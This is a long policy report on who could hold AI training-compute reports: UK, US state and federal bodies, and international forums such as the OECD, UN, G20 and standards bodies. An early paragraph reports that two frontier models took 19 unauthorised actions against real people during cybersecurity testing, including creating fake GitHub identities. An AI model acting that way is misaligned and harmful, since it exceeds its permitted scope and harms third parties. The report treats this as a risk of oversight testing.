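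The order contains no such ban, but it could cause a delay. If the institute counts as a "trusted partner", the American government can have the model for up to 30 days before the institute does, and the government has a say in whether the institute becomes a partner. If the institute doesn't count as one, the order doesn't include it in the sequence of access. Export controls are the greater threat to sharing, because Commerce showed in June that it can bar every foreign national from a model at once.

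The institute's technical record is strong, but its tests carry risks. In July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cybersecurity evaluations, including creating fake identities on GitHub. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off some of their safeguards. Nolan reports that the institute is now building network controls and live monitoring. A holder of records that also tests models would need to run the tests on separate systems so that the models could never reach the records.

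If the institute held compute reports, it would have the skill to question a developer's figures but would receive only what developers offered. If Heron's developer never approached it, the institute would have no file on Heron and could not open one. Parliament could change this by requiring reports from any developer that sells in Britain, as the EU does in its own market. The requirement would need a body with powers to investigate and fine, and some developers might speak less freely to testers who worked for that body. Britain could avoid that problem by giving the reports to a regulator and having the institute check them.

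### What the American states collect

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, passed in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a safety framework and face fines of up to $1 million per violation.

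The California Governor's Office of Emergency Services receives the summaries of risks from internal use and the incident reports described earlier. State law exempts both from public-records requests. From 2027, the office must publish an annual summary of incidents without identifying the companies.

None of this amounts to registration, because a developer doesn't have to notify the office when a model passes 10^26 or report the model's training compute. Officials can infer from the filings which companies consider themselves covered, but a company that wrongly decided it was exempt would not appear among them. If Heron's developer made that mistake, the office would have to learn of it from news reports or a whistleblower.

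New York comes closer with the RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027 and uses thresholds like California's. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the developer registrations described earlier. This is registration in the full sense because companies must file whether or not anything has gone wrong, but it covers the companies and not their models. Placing the office within a financial regulator also makes Narayan's plan for sharing reports with other states more practical.

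According to *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), Illinois has adopted a framework inspired by California's SB 53. Laws like SB 53 give officials safety documents and incident reports but do not by themselves create a model registry.

According to the Carnegie report, these states all rely on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, because companies know the most about the technology. Public bodies then check what the companies say. This approach is intended to produce evidence about risks before lawmakers choose stricter rules, because rules adopted too early might lock in the wrong practices.

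A year after SB 53 passed, California's means of checking what companies report are less developed than its reporting requirements. Ziosi and colleagues say that the state needs more capacity to evaluate models, must make sure that officials learn enough about serious incidents, and has to prepare for AI that automates its own research. Some basic choices are still open, including which companies the policies should cover, how detailed safety frameworks should be, and how the office that receives incident reports should sort them by urgency. The report offers more guidance on these choices than results, so it is too early to judge whether the law has made anyone safer.

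Finding people to do this work may be as hard as writing the rules. One of the report's writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which suggests the office is hiring specialists. But another has moved to Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has moved to OpenAI. States recruit from the same small group of experts as the companies they oversee, and the companies can pay more.

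State records also have an uncertain future. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and Congress could override those laws with a federal one. Federal lawmakers could also easily copy parts of the state laws, such as California's exclusion of smaller companies and New York's registration form.

### What the November 2026 chip rule lets Washington learn

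Export controls have become the US federal government's main source of compulsory information about computing power. For years they covered only the chips themselves, so a Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best chips could rent them in a data centre abroad. A Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes part of this gap. It requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

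An export licence application normally lists the parties, the type and number of items, and their intended use. Under the new rule, such an application could link a particular data centre and its chips to a Chinese customer. Suppose an operator in Southeast Asia applies for 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second. In 90 days, the chips could perform at most about 1.6 × 10^26 operations, or about 6 × 10^25 at 40 percent utilisation. BIS could conclude that the customer was able to train a model well above the EU's threshold in that time, but probably not one above 10^26.

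The application would not show whether the customer later used the chips to train one large model, run hundreds of experiments or answer questions from users. BIS can attach conditions to a licence, and if it required the operator to report usage every quarter, it would receive something like a cloud provider's compute report. BIS would then need staff to read those reports and compare them with what it knew about the developer.

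The rule would provide less information if it succeeded as a restriction. An operator that drops its Chinese customers to avoid the paperwork no longer has anything to declare, and those customers may move to chips that the US government can't trace. The rule also covers only part of the world's computing. An American company that rents 100,000 chips to an American developer in Texas does not need an export licence, so the Commerce Department may know more about a Chinese company's cluster in Malaysia than about the cluster that trained Heron.

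Earlier, in January 2024, the Commerce Department had proposed a broader rule that would have required US cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and report any that trained large AI models with potential for malicious cyber activity. The department had not finished the rule when Biden left office. The proposal was closer to compute reporting because it was triggered by a training run rather than the supply of chips, but it too would have left out American customers.

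### Which federal agency could hold the reports

If Congress or a future president restored compute reporting, someone would have to choose which agency would hold the reports. Four agencies are now the leading candidates, two of them in the Commerce Department. At NIST, one of the candidates, the relevant part is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute.

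| Test | BIS | CAISI | Energy Department | NSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Power to demand and punish** | Controls chip exports; can compel answers to industry surveys | None; works by agreement | Can survey large energy users; no general power over AI developers | Decides which models the 2026 order covers; cannot compel developers |
| **Technical skill** | Chips and supply chains | Testing models | Supercomputing and nuclear science | Hacking and defence against it |
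| **Protection of secrets** | Used to confidential trade data | Used to unreleased models | Long experience with nuclear secrets | Strong defences, but serious past leaks |
| **Coverage** | Chip sellers, data centres and some foreign customers | Five large developers | Large data centres, through their electricity | Volunteers at home; foreign developers through intelligence |
| **Speed of revision** | Can issue rules that take effect at once | Quick for voluntary standards | Little tested for AI | Can change a secret threshold without notice |
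| **Acceptance by other states** | Poor, because it restricts their chips | Best of the four | Some, from nuclear cooperation | Worst of the four |

BIS has the strongest case for collecting the reports because it designed the 2024 system and knows the chip industry. It can also still compel answers under the Defense Production Act, which it uses to survey other industries and which Trump's revocation did not affect. But Congress has to renew the Act periodically, and critics would probably object again that it does not fit routine AI reporting, so a new law would be safer. The bureau's main weakness is that it has little experience in judging models or research. It could check the arithmetic in a training report, but it could not determine whether a project in an allocation disclosure counted as safety research.

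CAISI is better at that sort of work. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were not yet public, according to Geo News' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that CAISI signed testing agreements with Microsoft, Google and xAI that month, and had already renegotiated its older ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. These agreements give CAISI better access than most regulators have, but they leave out other developers, and any company can let its agreement lapse. The earlier agreements also did not provide for publishing results, according to the Congressional Research Service. If CAISI became an enforcer, it could lose some of the cooperation its testing now depends on.

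The Energy Department is the least obvious candidate, but its laboratories run some of the world's most powerful supercomputers, and its staff have guarded nuclear secrets for decades. It could also provide a check that no developer controls, because large clusters use a lot of electricity. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 100,000 chips draw 140 megawatts, as much as a small city. The department's statistics agency has legal power to collect information from major energy users. Electricity records would show that a large cluster exists and how hard it is running, though not what it is computing. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would have the department run compulsory evaluations of models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

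The main arguments for the NSA are that it can defend files against foreign spies better than most civilian agencies, and that its intelligence work may reveal training runs by foreign developers that would never report to the US government. But its defences have failed before, most famously in 2013, when the contractor Edward Snowden took a large number of classified documents. Sastry and colleagues' warning about employees also applies to spy agencies. Many American companies and most foreign governments would also hesitate to share their research plans with an intelligence service.

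Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who co-sponsored the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, argues that AI oversight "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the threshold for covered models and decides which models cross it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. The paper proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which take no money from the developers they would assess. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners, and the security agencies would keep the final decision.

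The same separation would help with compute reports. BIS could receive them, CAISI could set the counting method and examine doubtful cases, and the Energy Department could compare reported clusters with electricity use. The NSA could advise on security and foreign developers without holding the reports. Because BIS and CAISI both answer to the commerce secretary, they could begin exchanging records without an agreement between departments. This arrangement also carries a risk, because the secretary's job includes promoting American industry, and an official who wants a company to beat its Chinese rivals may be slow to question its figures. A law giving CAISI's technical staff the right to publish their own findings would make pressure from the secretary harder to hide.

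## Existing international forums as holders

If the US Commerce Department held compute reports on American developers, officials in Brussels, London and Seoul would still have to request them from the US government. An international forum could receive reports from several countries, and using an existing one would spare governments from creating a new organisation. Some forums already have staff, members and a reporting form for companies. None can compel a company to file, so all would depend on national laws or voluntary reporting.

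### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The closest thing to an international reporting system for AI companies is a voluntary questionnaire run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. It grew out of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 began in 2023 under Japan's presidency. The G7 wrote a code of conduct with 11 actions for developers of advanced AI, such as assessing risks and reporting publicly on their systems. In 2024 it asked the OECD to find a way to monitor whether companies followed the code, and the OECD opened the questionnaire in February 2025.

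*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) examines the first round of reporting, in which companies answered 39 mostly open questions. By late November 2025 the OECD had received 24 reports, including nine from Japan and seven from the United States. They ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described the whole company's practices, ten also gave details of particular models, and only one focused on models. Some organisations wrote as developers of AI and others as users. These differences made the reports hard for readers to compare, and nobody could have compiled a list of models from them.

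The OECD launched a simpler version in May 2026, with more tick-boxes and separate guidance for companies that build models, build applications or only use AI. More than 50 organisations promised to complete it, according to the OECD (2026). By the end of November, the OECD's list showed 35 new reports, including ten from France, eight from Japan and seven from the United States. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and a private school in South Korea had filed. The French developer Mistral AI had promised a report in May but was not on the list.

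The new form, the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, has 31 numbered questions. None is about training compute, the number of chips a company uses or the models it has made. The closest is a tick-box for companies that do research on "computational efficiency". While Heron was in internal use, its developer could answer every question truthfully without revealing that the model existed.

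Some of the answers would still help a holder of compute reports. Companies describe how they decide that a risk is too severe, who approves a release and how they isolate systems during tests. They also state whether any government AI institute took part in their testing. A registry could link each model's entry to its developer's latest report instead of asking for the same information again.

Under the terms in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff confirm that an organisation is in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work, but they do not assess the substance of its answers. The OECD can ask for further information that it won't publish, and it can remove an organisation from its list for filing false information or acting contrary to its report. However, staff would have to learn of false answers from someone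 else, and a company removed from the list would lose little more than the display of its logo on a web page.

The OECD's lack of confidentiality is a greater obstacle to compute reporting than its weak checking. It publishes every report in full, without screening it first, and forbids companies to include confidential information, so they could not use it to report planned training runs. They could report a few public facts, such as the names of released models and whether training each one took more than 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. This would add almost no work for companies, since the largest ones must already calculate their training compute for the European Commission.

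The OECD has handled confidential information better in tax. Large multinational companies report their country-by-country profits to their home tax authority, which sends the reports to other authorities through an encrypted system that the OECD helped build. The OECD does not need to read the reports. A similar channel could carry compute reports between national holders, if those holders existed and their laws let them share the reports.

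The second version of the questionnaire came about 15 months after the first. If training compute keeps growing about fourfold a year, the largest runs will grow almost sixfold in that time. The OECD could avoid outdated thresholds by leaving them out of the questionnaire and asking how much training compute was used.

Coverage and acceptance are good among Western allies and poor elsewhere. An organisation can take part only if its country belongs to the OECD or a related partnership on AI, or has adopted the OECD's AI recommendation. China meets none of these conditions. The partnership had 47 members by 2026, including India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia, but many developing countries regard it as a Western instrument, according to *Developments in the internet governance environment April to June 2026* (2026), a survey by DENIC, the registry for German web addresses. Even the G7's interest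 may be fading. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) note in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that G7 leaders did not mention the Hiroshima process in the texts they adopted at their June 2026 summit.

### The OECD's statistics on national computing capacity

The OECD separately measures where AI computing power is available. In 2023, its experts found that no country had data on its national AI compute capacity, according to the OECD's *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence*. A later working paper, *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence*, sets out a way to fill part of that gap. Researchers count the largest cloud providers' "cloud regions", the places where the providers keep their hardware, and use public information to find which regions offer chips suited to AI. The OECD has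 since automated the work and now collects data on smaller units within each region.

The OECD can produce these statistics without new laws because no company has to file anything for them. But they show where chips are for rent, not how many there are or who is using them. Two countries with one region each could look alike even if one had 500 advanced chips and the other 50,000. The method also leaves out data centres that developers keep for themselves. If Heron's developer trained it on its own cluster in Texas, that cluster would not appear.

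A holder could use the statistics to look for missing reports. Suppose the OECD's data showed that three large providers rented out advanced chips in one country, but the holder received cloud reports from only two of them. The holder's staff would then know which company to ask about.

The OECD could go further and ask governments for national totals, which would suit an organisation that has long collected statistics from its members. Each national holder would add up its companies' reports and send only the sum. This conceals each company's figure if there are many companies, but few countries have more than a handful of large developers. In a country with two, each could subtract its own figure from the published total and learn its rival's. The OECD might therefore have to combine the totals of several countries or delay publication by a year.

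### The network of government AI institutes

Governments agreed at the Seoul summit in 2024 to link their national AI safety institutes. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco that November. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which the United Kingdom coordinates.

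The members compare and improve ways of testing models. In their first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to find out why laboratories that run similar tests get different results. Later exercises covered more languages and tested AI agents for problems such as leaking sensitive information. Small differences in setup can change a score, so countries need this work before they can rely on each other's tests.

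The institutes could do the same for compute. Several could each calculate one model's training compute from the same technical records and compare their answers. If the answers differed by more than the 30 percent the European Commission allows, the institutes would know that the counting rules were unclear. No other forum has as many people able to do this.

But the network has no shared store of records and no power over developers. Each institute gets access through national law or its own agreements with companies, so an agreement with the British institute does not entitle Japan to see the same files. The first joint exercise avoided this problem because Meta had already published Llama's weights. Unreleased models are much harder to share. In September 2026, the White House asked American companies to hold new models back from the British institute, which showed that even a close ally's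 access could depend on the US government.

The members' different roles add another difficulty. The EU takes part through its AI Office, which can fine developers, while most of the other institutes only do research and testing. A company that speaks freely to the UK's testers might be more careful if it expected its answers to reach the AI Office. Members could agree to share methods and conclusions but not companies' files, which would protect the testers' access but rule out a common registry.

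China was not a founding member. The network could probably reach most leading Western developers through its members, but its only direct way to learn about a Chinese model would be to test the version its developer had released.

### The AI summits

Britain hosted the first international AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed its declaration. Seoul, Paris and New Delhi have hosted since. Geneva will follow in 2027 and Abu Dhabi in 2028.

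The AI summits have no permanent secretariat. Each host invites the guests, chooses the subject and hires the staff, most of whom move on to other work when the summit ends. The Seoul summit concentrated on safety. In Paris, US Vice-President JD Vance attacked European regulation, and in New Delhi, Prime Minister Narendra Modi emphasised development in poorer countries. There would be no office to receive a compute report submitted between summits, and the next host might have no interest in it.

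Summits have been better at starting work that others continue. The governments at Bletchley commissioned a regular scientific review of AI's risks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) is the latest edition. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser, but the experts who wrote it had full control of its content. The network of institutes and several sets of company promises also began at summits, though companies have kept those promises unevenly.

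The OECD has since built some of those promises into its questionnaire. At New Delhi, companies promised to publish statistics on how people use AI and to test models in more languages, and the 2026 Hiroshima form covers both subjects. In 2027, the Swiss hosts could ask developers to promise a yearly compute figure, which the OECD could then collect. Companies would still have to agree, and the OECD's rule against confidential information would limit what they could report.

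### The UN panel and Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The UN chose the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 applicants. The panel published its first findings on 1 July 2026 and will publish a full report in 2027, according to the UN (2026).

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes the panel's mandate as "strictly scientific, non-political". The panel assesses evidence, but no one is required to provide it. The panel reported that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 percent. The same shares appear in a 2025 dataset that Epoch AI compiled largely from public sources. The panel would be a natural user of compute totals from governments,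 since it now has to rely on outsiders' estimates.

Making the panel the holder would be a mistake. Its co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, declined to make policy recommendations because they thought this would politicise the evidence. Deciding whether an American or Chinese company had filed a false report would be far more political than making recommendations. The panel's members are also scientists from many countries who serve for three years, rather than vetted staff with a secure building.

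The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. It drew more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. Its main product was the co-chairs' summary, which records points of agreement on subjects such as human rights, children's safety and help for developing countries. Governments did not adopt a reporting rule or assign anyone to write one.

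They could not easily have done so. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) explains that the Dialogue is a "non-negotiating format" that lasts two days a year. It received no new money from the UN's regular budget and depends on voluntary contributions and staff from existing UN offices.

Governments also came to Geneva with other priorities. In the more than 1,500 written submissions sent beforehand, they were the only group to put building their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. More than 150 countries have no major AI computing hub, according to UN agency figures cited by Camelli and de Mooij, so the urgent concern for most members is getting access to compute.

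Almost every country belongs to the UN, so it scores best of the forums on acceptance and worst on protecting secrets. If each of its 193 members independently had the 2 percent yearly chance of a leak used in the earlier illustration, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be 98 percent. A UN body that held the reports would therefore have to share only its conclusions with members and withhold the underlying files.

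Camelli and de Mooij want the Dialogue to lead to a global roadmap with minimum standards for disclosure and a UN platform to help countries accept one another's documents. The General Assembly has so far authorised only one more Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, and will review the whole arrangement that autumn. The adviser the United States sent to Geneva spoke about adoption and growth.

### The G20 and the Manchester Compact

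The G20's membership is close to ideal for compute reporting because it includes the United States, China, the EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea and India, where nearly all frontier developers are based. But like the summits, it has no permanent secretariat, and a different country leads it and sets the agenda each year.

The United States led the G20 in 2026. On 2 September, innovation ministers meeting in North Carolina agreed on a statement that covers AI, and US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said all 20 members accepted it (IANS, 2026). The ministers said that each country should make its own rules for emerging technologies and "preserve national sovereignty" over them (G20, 2026). *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (G20, 2026), which accompanied the statement, favours using existing rules for each sector, adding new ones only to fill gaps, and cooperating voluntarily.

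Neither text mentions training compute, model registries or frontier models. In the closest passage, on supply chains, ministers want better access to "non-sensitive data on global production capacity". Data on chip factories would fit that description, and yearly output figures would help an auditor estimate how many advanced chips exist but would not show who bought them. Ministers also limited the sharing to what members volunteer.

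Britain will lead the G20 in 2027 and wants something more ambitious. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) outlines a proposed "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
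- AI serves good purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The terms on openness and checking have nearly the same purpose as a compute report, but Britain has not said what developers would disclose, to whom, or who would choose the experts. The published outline mentions neither compute nor a registry. The AI Security Institute may fill some of these gaps when it publishes details of new international standards, due before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

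Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the British government is putting an international agreement ahead of a domestic law. Britain is therefore asking other countries to support duties that its own developers do not have, and it has no national holder to offer as an example. A short British law requiring compute reports would make the proposal more convincing, though it might make the American government more suspicious of it.

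Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs both the United States and China on board. Both accepted the September statement, but it required almost nothing of them. A Compact that put one body in charge of everyone's records would contradict the sovereignty language G20 ministers had approved only months before. A Compact under which each member named a national holder and used the same form would fit that language much better. The ministers also left room for "engagement in international discussions", in which the 20 national holders could discuss their comparable records.

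### What the standards bodies could write

A common form needs an agreed method of counting compute. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) already publish joint standards for managing AI risks and information security, and companies can cite several of them in their Hiroshima reports. An ISO/IEC standard for compute reports could specify how to treat synthetic data, failed attempts in reinforcement learning and calculations at different levels of precision. Heron's developer could then make one calculation for the EU, California and South Korea, even if each applied a different threshold.

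ISO's members are national standards organisations, including those of the United States and China. This gives its standards wider acceptance than a method from the European Commission or the Frontier Model Forum would have. But the engineers who draft ISO standards often work for large companies, so the companies that file reports could still shape the rules for counting compute. Governments and universities would need to send their own experts to balance this influence.

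Writing a new standard often takes about three years. A threshold in it could be badly out of date by publication, but a method of counting should last longer. The standard should therefore define how to count compute and leave regulators to set the thresholds.

ISO does not inspect companies or collect their records. Independent firms audit companies against its AI management system standard, ISO/IEC 42001, and issue the certificates. A certificate shows that a company has procedures for managing AI, but not that any particular figure it reports is correct. Auditors could learn to check compute figures too, but a regulator would still have to receive the results and decide how to respond when a company fails the check.

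The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, also writes standards. ITU (2025) calls for common measures of AI's environmental effects and for openness about energy use at every stage of an AI system's life. Its standards could help indirectly, because officials can roughly check a cluster's compute if its operator reports electricity use in a standard way. The ITU is also working on standards for AI benchmarks.

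Unlike ISO, the ITU keeps an important international register, which covers radio frequencies. Governments notify the ITU of the frequencies they have assigned because a recorded frequency gains international protection against interference from others. The ITU has no comparable mandate for AI, and a government gains no such protection by registering a model. The radio register suggests that an international AI register would attract more filings if entry brought a benefit, such as faster approval in other countries.

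### The Council of Europe convention

In 2024 the Council of Europe, a 46-member human rights organisation separate from the EU, produced the first international treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The United States, Britain and the EU were among the first to sign it, and countries outside Europe can join.

The convention has some of the formal procedures and staff support that the G20 and the summits lack. Countries must report on how they carry it out within two years of joining and periodically after that. They also discuss how the treaty is applied at a conference supported by the Council of Europe's permanent staff. A government could mention its compute reporting law in its report, and the conference could recommend that other countries adopt one.

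However, the reports come from states and cover human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each country may apply the convention's duties directly to private companies or deal with them in another way. The convention mostly excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, and it does not cover national defence. A developer that kept Heron for its own research would usually fall outside the convention. Countries could negotiate an additional protocol on compute, but human rights specialists run the convention, and checking compute figures would require very different staff.

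### China's proposed organisation and an American-led alternative

Premier Li Qiang proposed a Chinese-led forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in Shanghai in July 2025. Its statutes, membership and mandate were still unclear when DENIC's survey ended in June 2026. The following month, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it, according to Tanner and colleagues. Chinese officials say they are speeding up work on the organisation, which will probably have its headquarters in Shanghai.

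WAICO is described as a way for countries to cooperate on innovation, and China has presented it to poorer countries as help in building their own AI. Nothing published so far gives it the task of collecting compute reports or listing models. Experts who discussed the signing at a meeting later that month noted that no Western country and few African ones had joined, and some thought it was mainly for show.

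WAICO might have the advantage of being able to reach Chinese developers, whom neither the OECD's questionnaire nor the network of institutes reaches. China could ask them to file with WAICO, or it could pass on records from the Cyberspace Administration. But those records were not designed to measure compute, so China would first have to collect new information at home. It would then have to persuade other members that records held in Shanghai were safe from the Chinese government. American developers would almost certainly not file with WAICO.

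The United States leads a rival group called Pax Silica, which aims to secure supplies of chips, AI equipment and rare earths. It had 24 signatories after a summit in June 2026. The State Department is offering money for a platform that would check the origin of chips and other goods and speed them through customs, starting with a trial in Panama. This is the closest any of these forums has come to a chip registry. Like the ITU's register, it would offer participants a benefit, in this case faster shipping.

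To become a chip registry, the platform would have to track chips after they left the port and record who owned them and where they ran. It would still miss chips that travelled by other routes. China would, with some reason, see a chip record controlled by the US government as a tool for enforcing export controls.

### The forums against the five tasks

| Forum | Receive records | Check them | Store them securely | Share them | Trigger action |
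|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OECD** | Voluntary company reports, without compute figures | Completeness and links only | No confidential reports | Publishes reports in full; also publishes compute statistics | Can remove a company from its list |
| **Network of AI institutes** | None in common | Joint tests of models | No common store | Methods and some results | No |
| **AI summits** | None | No | No | Declarations and a scientific review | Can prompt new promises |
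| **UN panel and Dialogue** | No company filings | Panel assesses existing evidence | No | Reports and public discussion | No |
| **G20** | None | No | No | Ministers' statements | No |
| **ISO and IEC** | None | Write methods that auditors use | No | Published standards | No |
| **ITU** | Radio frequencies, not AI models | Benchmark standards, still in progress | No AI records | Published standards | No |
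| **Council of Europe convention** | Reports from states | States discuss them | No company files | Among member states | Can recommend changes |
| **WAICO** | None known | None known | None known | Planned cooperation | None known |
| **Pax Silica** | Planned data on shipments | Planned checks of origin | Not yet built | Not yet settled | May speed up a shipment |

No forum in the table receives training compute figures or entries for individual models. None checks whether the information companies do file is true, runs a secure shared store for confidential records, or can order a test when a report raises concern. For now, only national authorities and the EU could do those three jobs. The forums could supply a common reporting form and a way to exchange results.

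## How overlapping venues are mapped, and how their records could be joined

National authorities receive the filings and international forums host the talks, so nobody sees all the records on any one large model. Political scientists call this a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions that govern the same subject with no agreed ranking.

### The idea of a regime complex

In international relations, a regime is the set of rules and procedures that states accept for one subject, usually built around a single treaty. Scholars long studied regimes one at a time. Raustiala and Victor argued in *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (2004) that this approach no longer worked, using seeds and plant genes as their example.

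For most of history anyone could use plant genetic resources freely. When biotechnology made them valuable, companies sought patents on improved plants, and states claimed wild plants as national property. The rules ended up in five places: a 1961 convention on the rights of plant breeders, agreements under the UN's food agency, a network of seed banks, world trade rules on patents, and a 1992 treaty on biodiversity. Different officials negotiated them at different times, and none of the five had authority over the others.

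Raustiala and Victor expected four patterns in any regime complex, and compute reporting already shows signs of them:

- Old rules shape new ones. California and South Korea both use 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in President Biden's revoked order.
- Governments and companies look for the forum that suits them best, which scholars call forum shopping.
- Rules conflict where they meet, because nobody negotiates them all together.
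- Negotiators agree on broad wording and leave officials to work out its meaning, as with "serious incidents" in the EU's AI Act.

*The Rise of International Regime Complexity* (Alter and Raustiala, 2018) argues that the lack of a ranking among international institutions matters most. Within a country, a court or parliament can usually settle a conflict between two agencies. Internationally, the UN Charter has a clause giving it precedence over other treaties, the EU's top court claims precedence for EU law, and there is no agreed way to decide between them. Even two bodies with the same member states can interpret a rule differently if one employs economists and the other environmental specialists. Alter and Raustiala distinguish these overlapping institutions, which they call regime complexes, from networks of national regulators, who exchange information but generally claim no authority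 abroad. The network of AI institutes is closer to a network of regulators.

Few scholars regard a regime complex as ideal. Keohane (2010) said in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* that one comprehensive regime would be better, but that a complex was the best available under the political conditions of the time. Keohane and Victor set six standards for a good complex: coherence, effectiveness, determinacy (rules clear enough to follow), sustainability, accountability and epistemic quality (rules based on sound knowledge).

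### Maps of the AI venues

The simplest way to map AI venues is to count them. Global Partners Digital's *Navigating the Global AI Governance Landscape* (2023) found more than 50 active international initiatives, nearly a quarter of them in the UN system. Only two, the EU AI Act and the Council of Europe convention, aimed at binding rules across borders. The report also examined how well initiatives fit with human rights and found few good opportunities for outsiders to take part. Its last update is dated February 2026, but the text still describes the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park as upcoming, so it leaves out the network of AI institutes and the OECD's questionnaire for companies. A count also gives a yearly conference the same weight as a regulator that can fine companies.

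A two-by-two grid shows who started each initiative and whether it works through an existing institution. For early 2021, the main entries are:

| | Existing institution | New institution |
|---|---|---|
| **Led by governments** | G7, G20, UN talks on autonomous weapons, Council of Europe | Global Partnership on AI, AI Partnership for Defense |
| **Led by others, including the staff of international organisations** | UN, European Commission, OECD, standards bodies | Partnership on AI |

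Most of the activity ran through existing institutions, with the OECD at the centre. The G20 had endorsed the OECD's AI principles, and the OECD hosted the Global Partnership's secretariat. The grid does not show what each body can do. The European Commission and the OECD are in the same box, although only the Commission can fine developers.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sorts venues by four functions: building scientific understanding, setting standards, sharing AI's benefits, and protecting collective security. Compute records serve both science and security, but scientists want to publish information that security officials want to keep secret. The paper suggests that a scientific body could also keep a registry of advances in civilian AI, and cites a clearing house through which governments share information on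 genetically modified organisms. Such a registry would work for released models but would be a poor place for a developer's training plans.

The paper's aviation example is more useful here. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits governments' oversight of aviation. It publishes safety audit results but shares security audit results only among member states. One institution can therefore serve both functions if it keeps the records separate. Sorting by function shows which jobs need doing, but not whether the body given a job has the staff or powers to do it.

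Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Global AI governance* that AI has only a "weak" regime complex. Some institutions are linked, as when the G7 uses OECD work, but most work separately. Roberts and colleagues blame rivalry between states, above all the United States and China, and a crowded set of international institutions that adapt slowly. Several standards bodies work on AI at once, so companies can choose among them.

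Governments can also endorse the same principle and apply it differently. All G20 members endorse fairness in AI, but Roberts and colleagues point out that the EU has applied it by banning facial recognition technologies, while China permits technology that recognises people's ethnicity. They recommend aligning goals, sharing more information and creating ways to resolve conflicts between institutions. The OECD could supply common measurements for now, preferably at the G20's request. The researchers' assessment of how well institutions cooperate is a judgement, so another researcher could not reproduce it as easily as a count.

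Partnership on AI's *Decoding AI Governance*, published jointly with Microsoft, maps documents. Its "stack" orders them from abstract declarations at the top to technical standards at the bottom, and its "map" adds subjects such as transparency and safety. It labels some documents that others build on "anchors", and the documents that build on them "hooks".

*New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) describes an April 2026 meeting about this work. The stack had grown from eight layers to 15 between 2020 and 2025. Participants warned that the anchors would lose their value if there were too many. They also wanted live maps that could track changes in an institution's role, for instance from research to enforcement.

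Because this method traces connections, it is the most useful of these methods for designing a common form. But it can group two documents under "transparency" even if only one of them requires a compute figure. Partnership on AI calls its map "far from exhaustive". Microsoft also has an interest in the subject, since it develops models and rents out chips.

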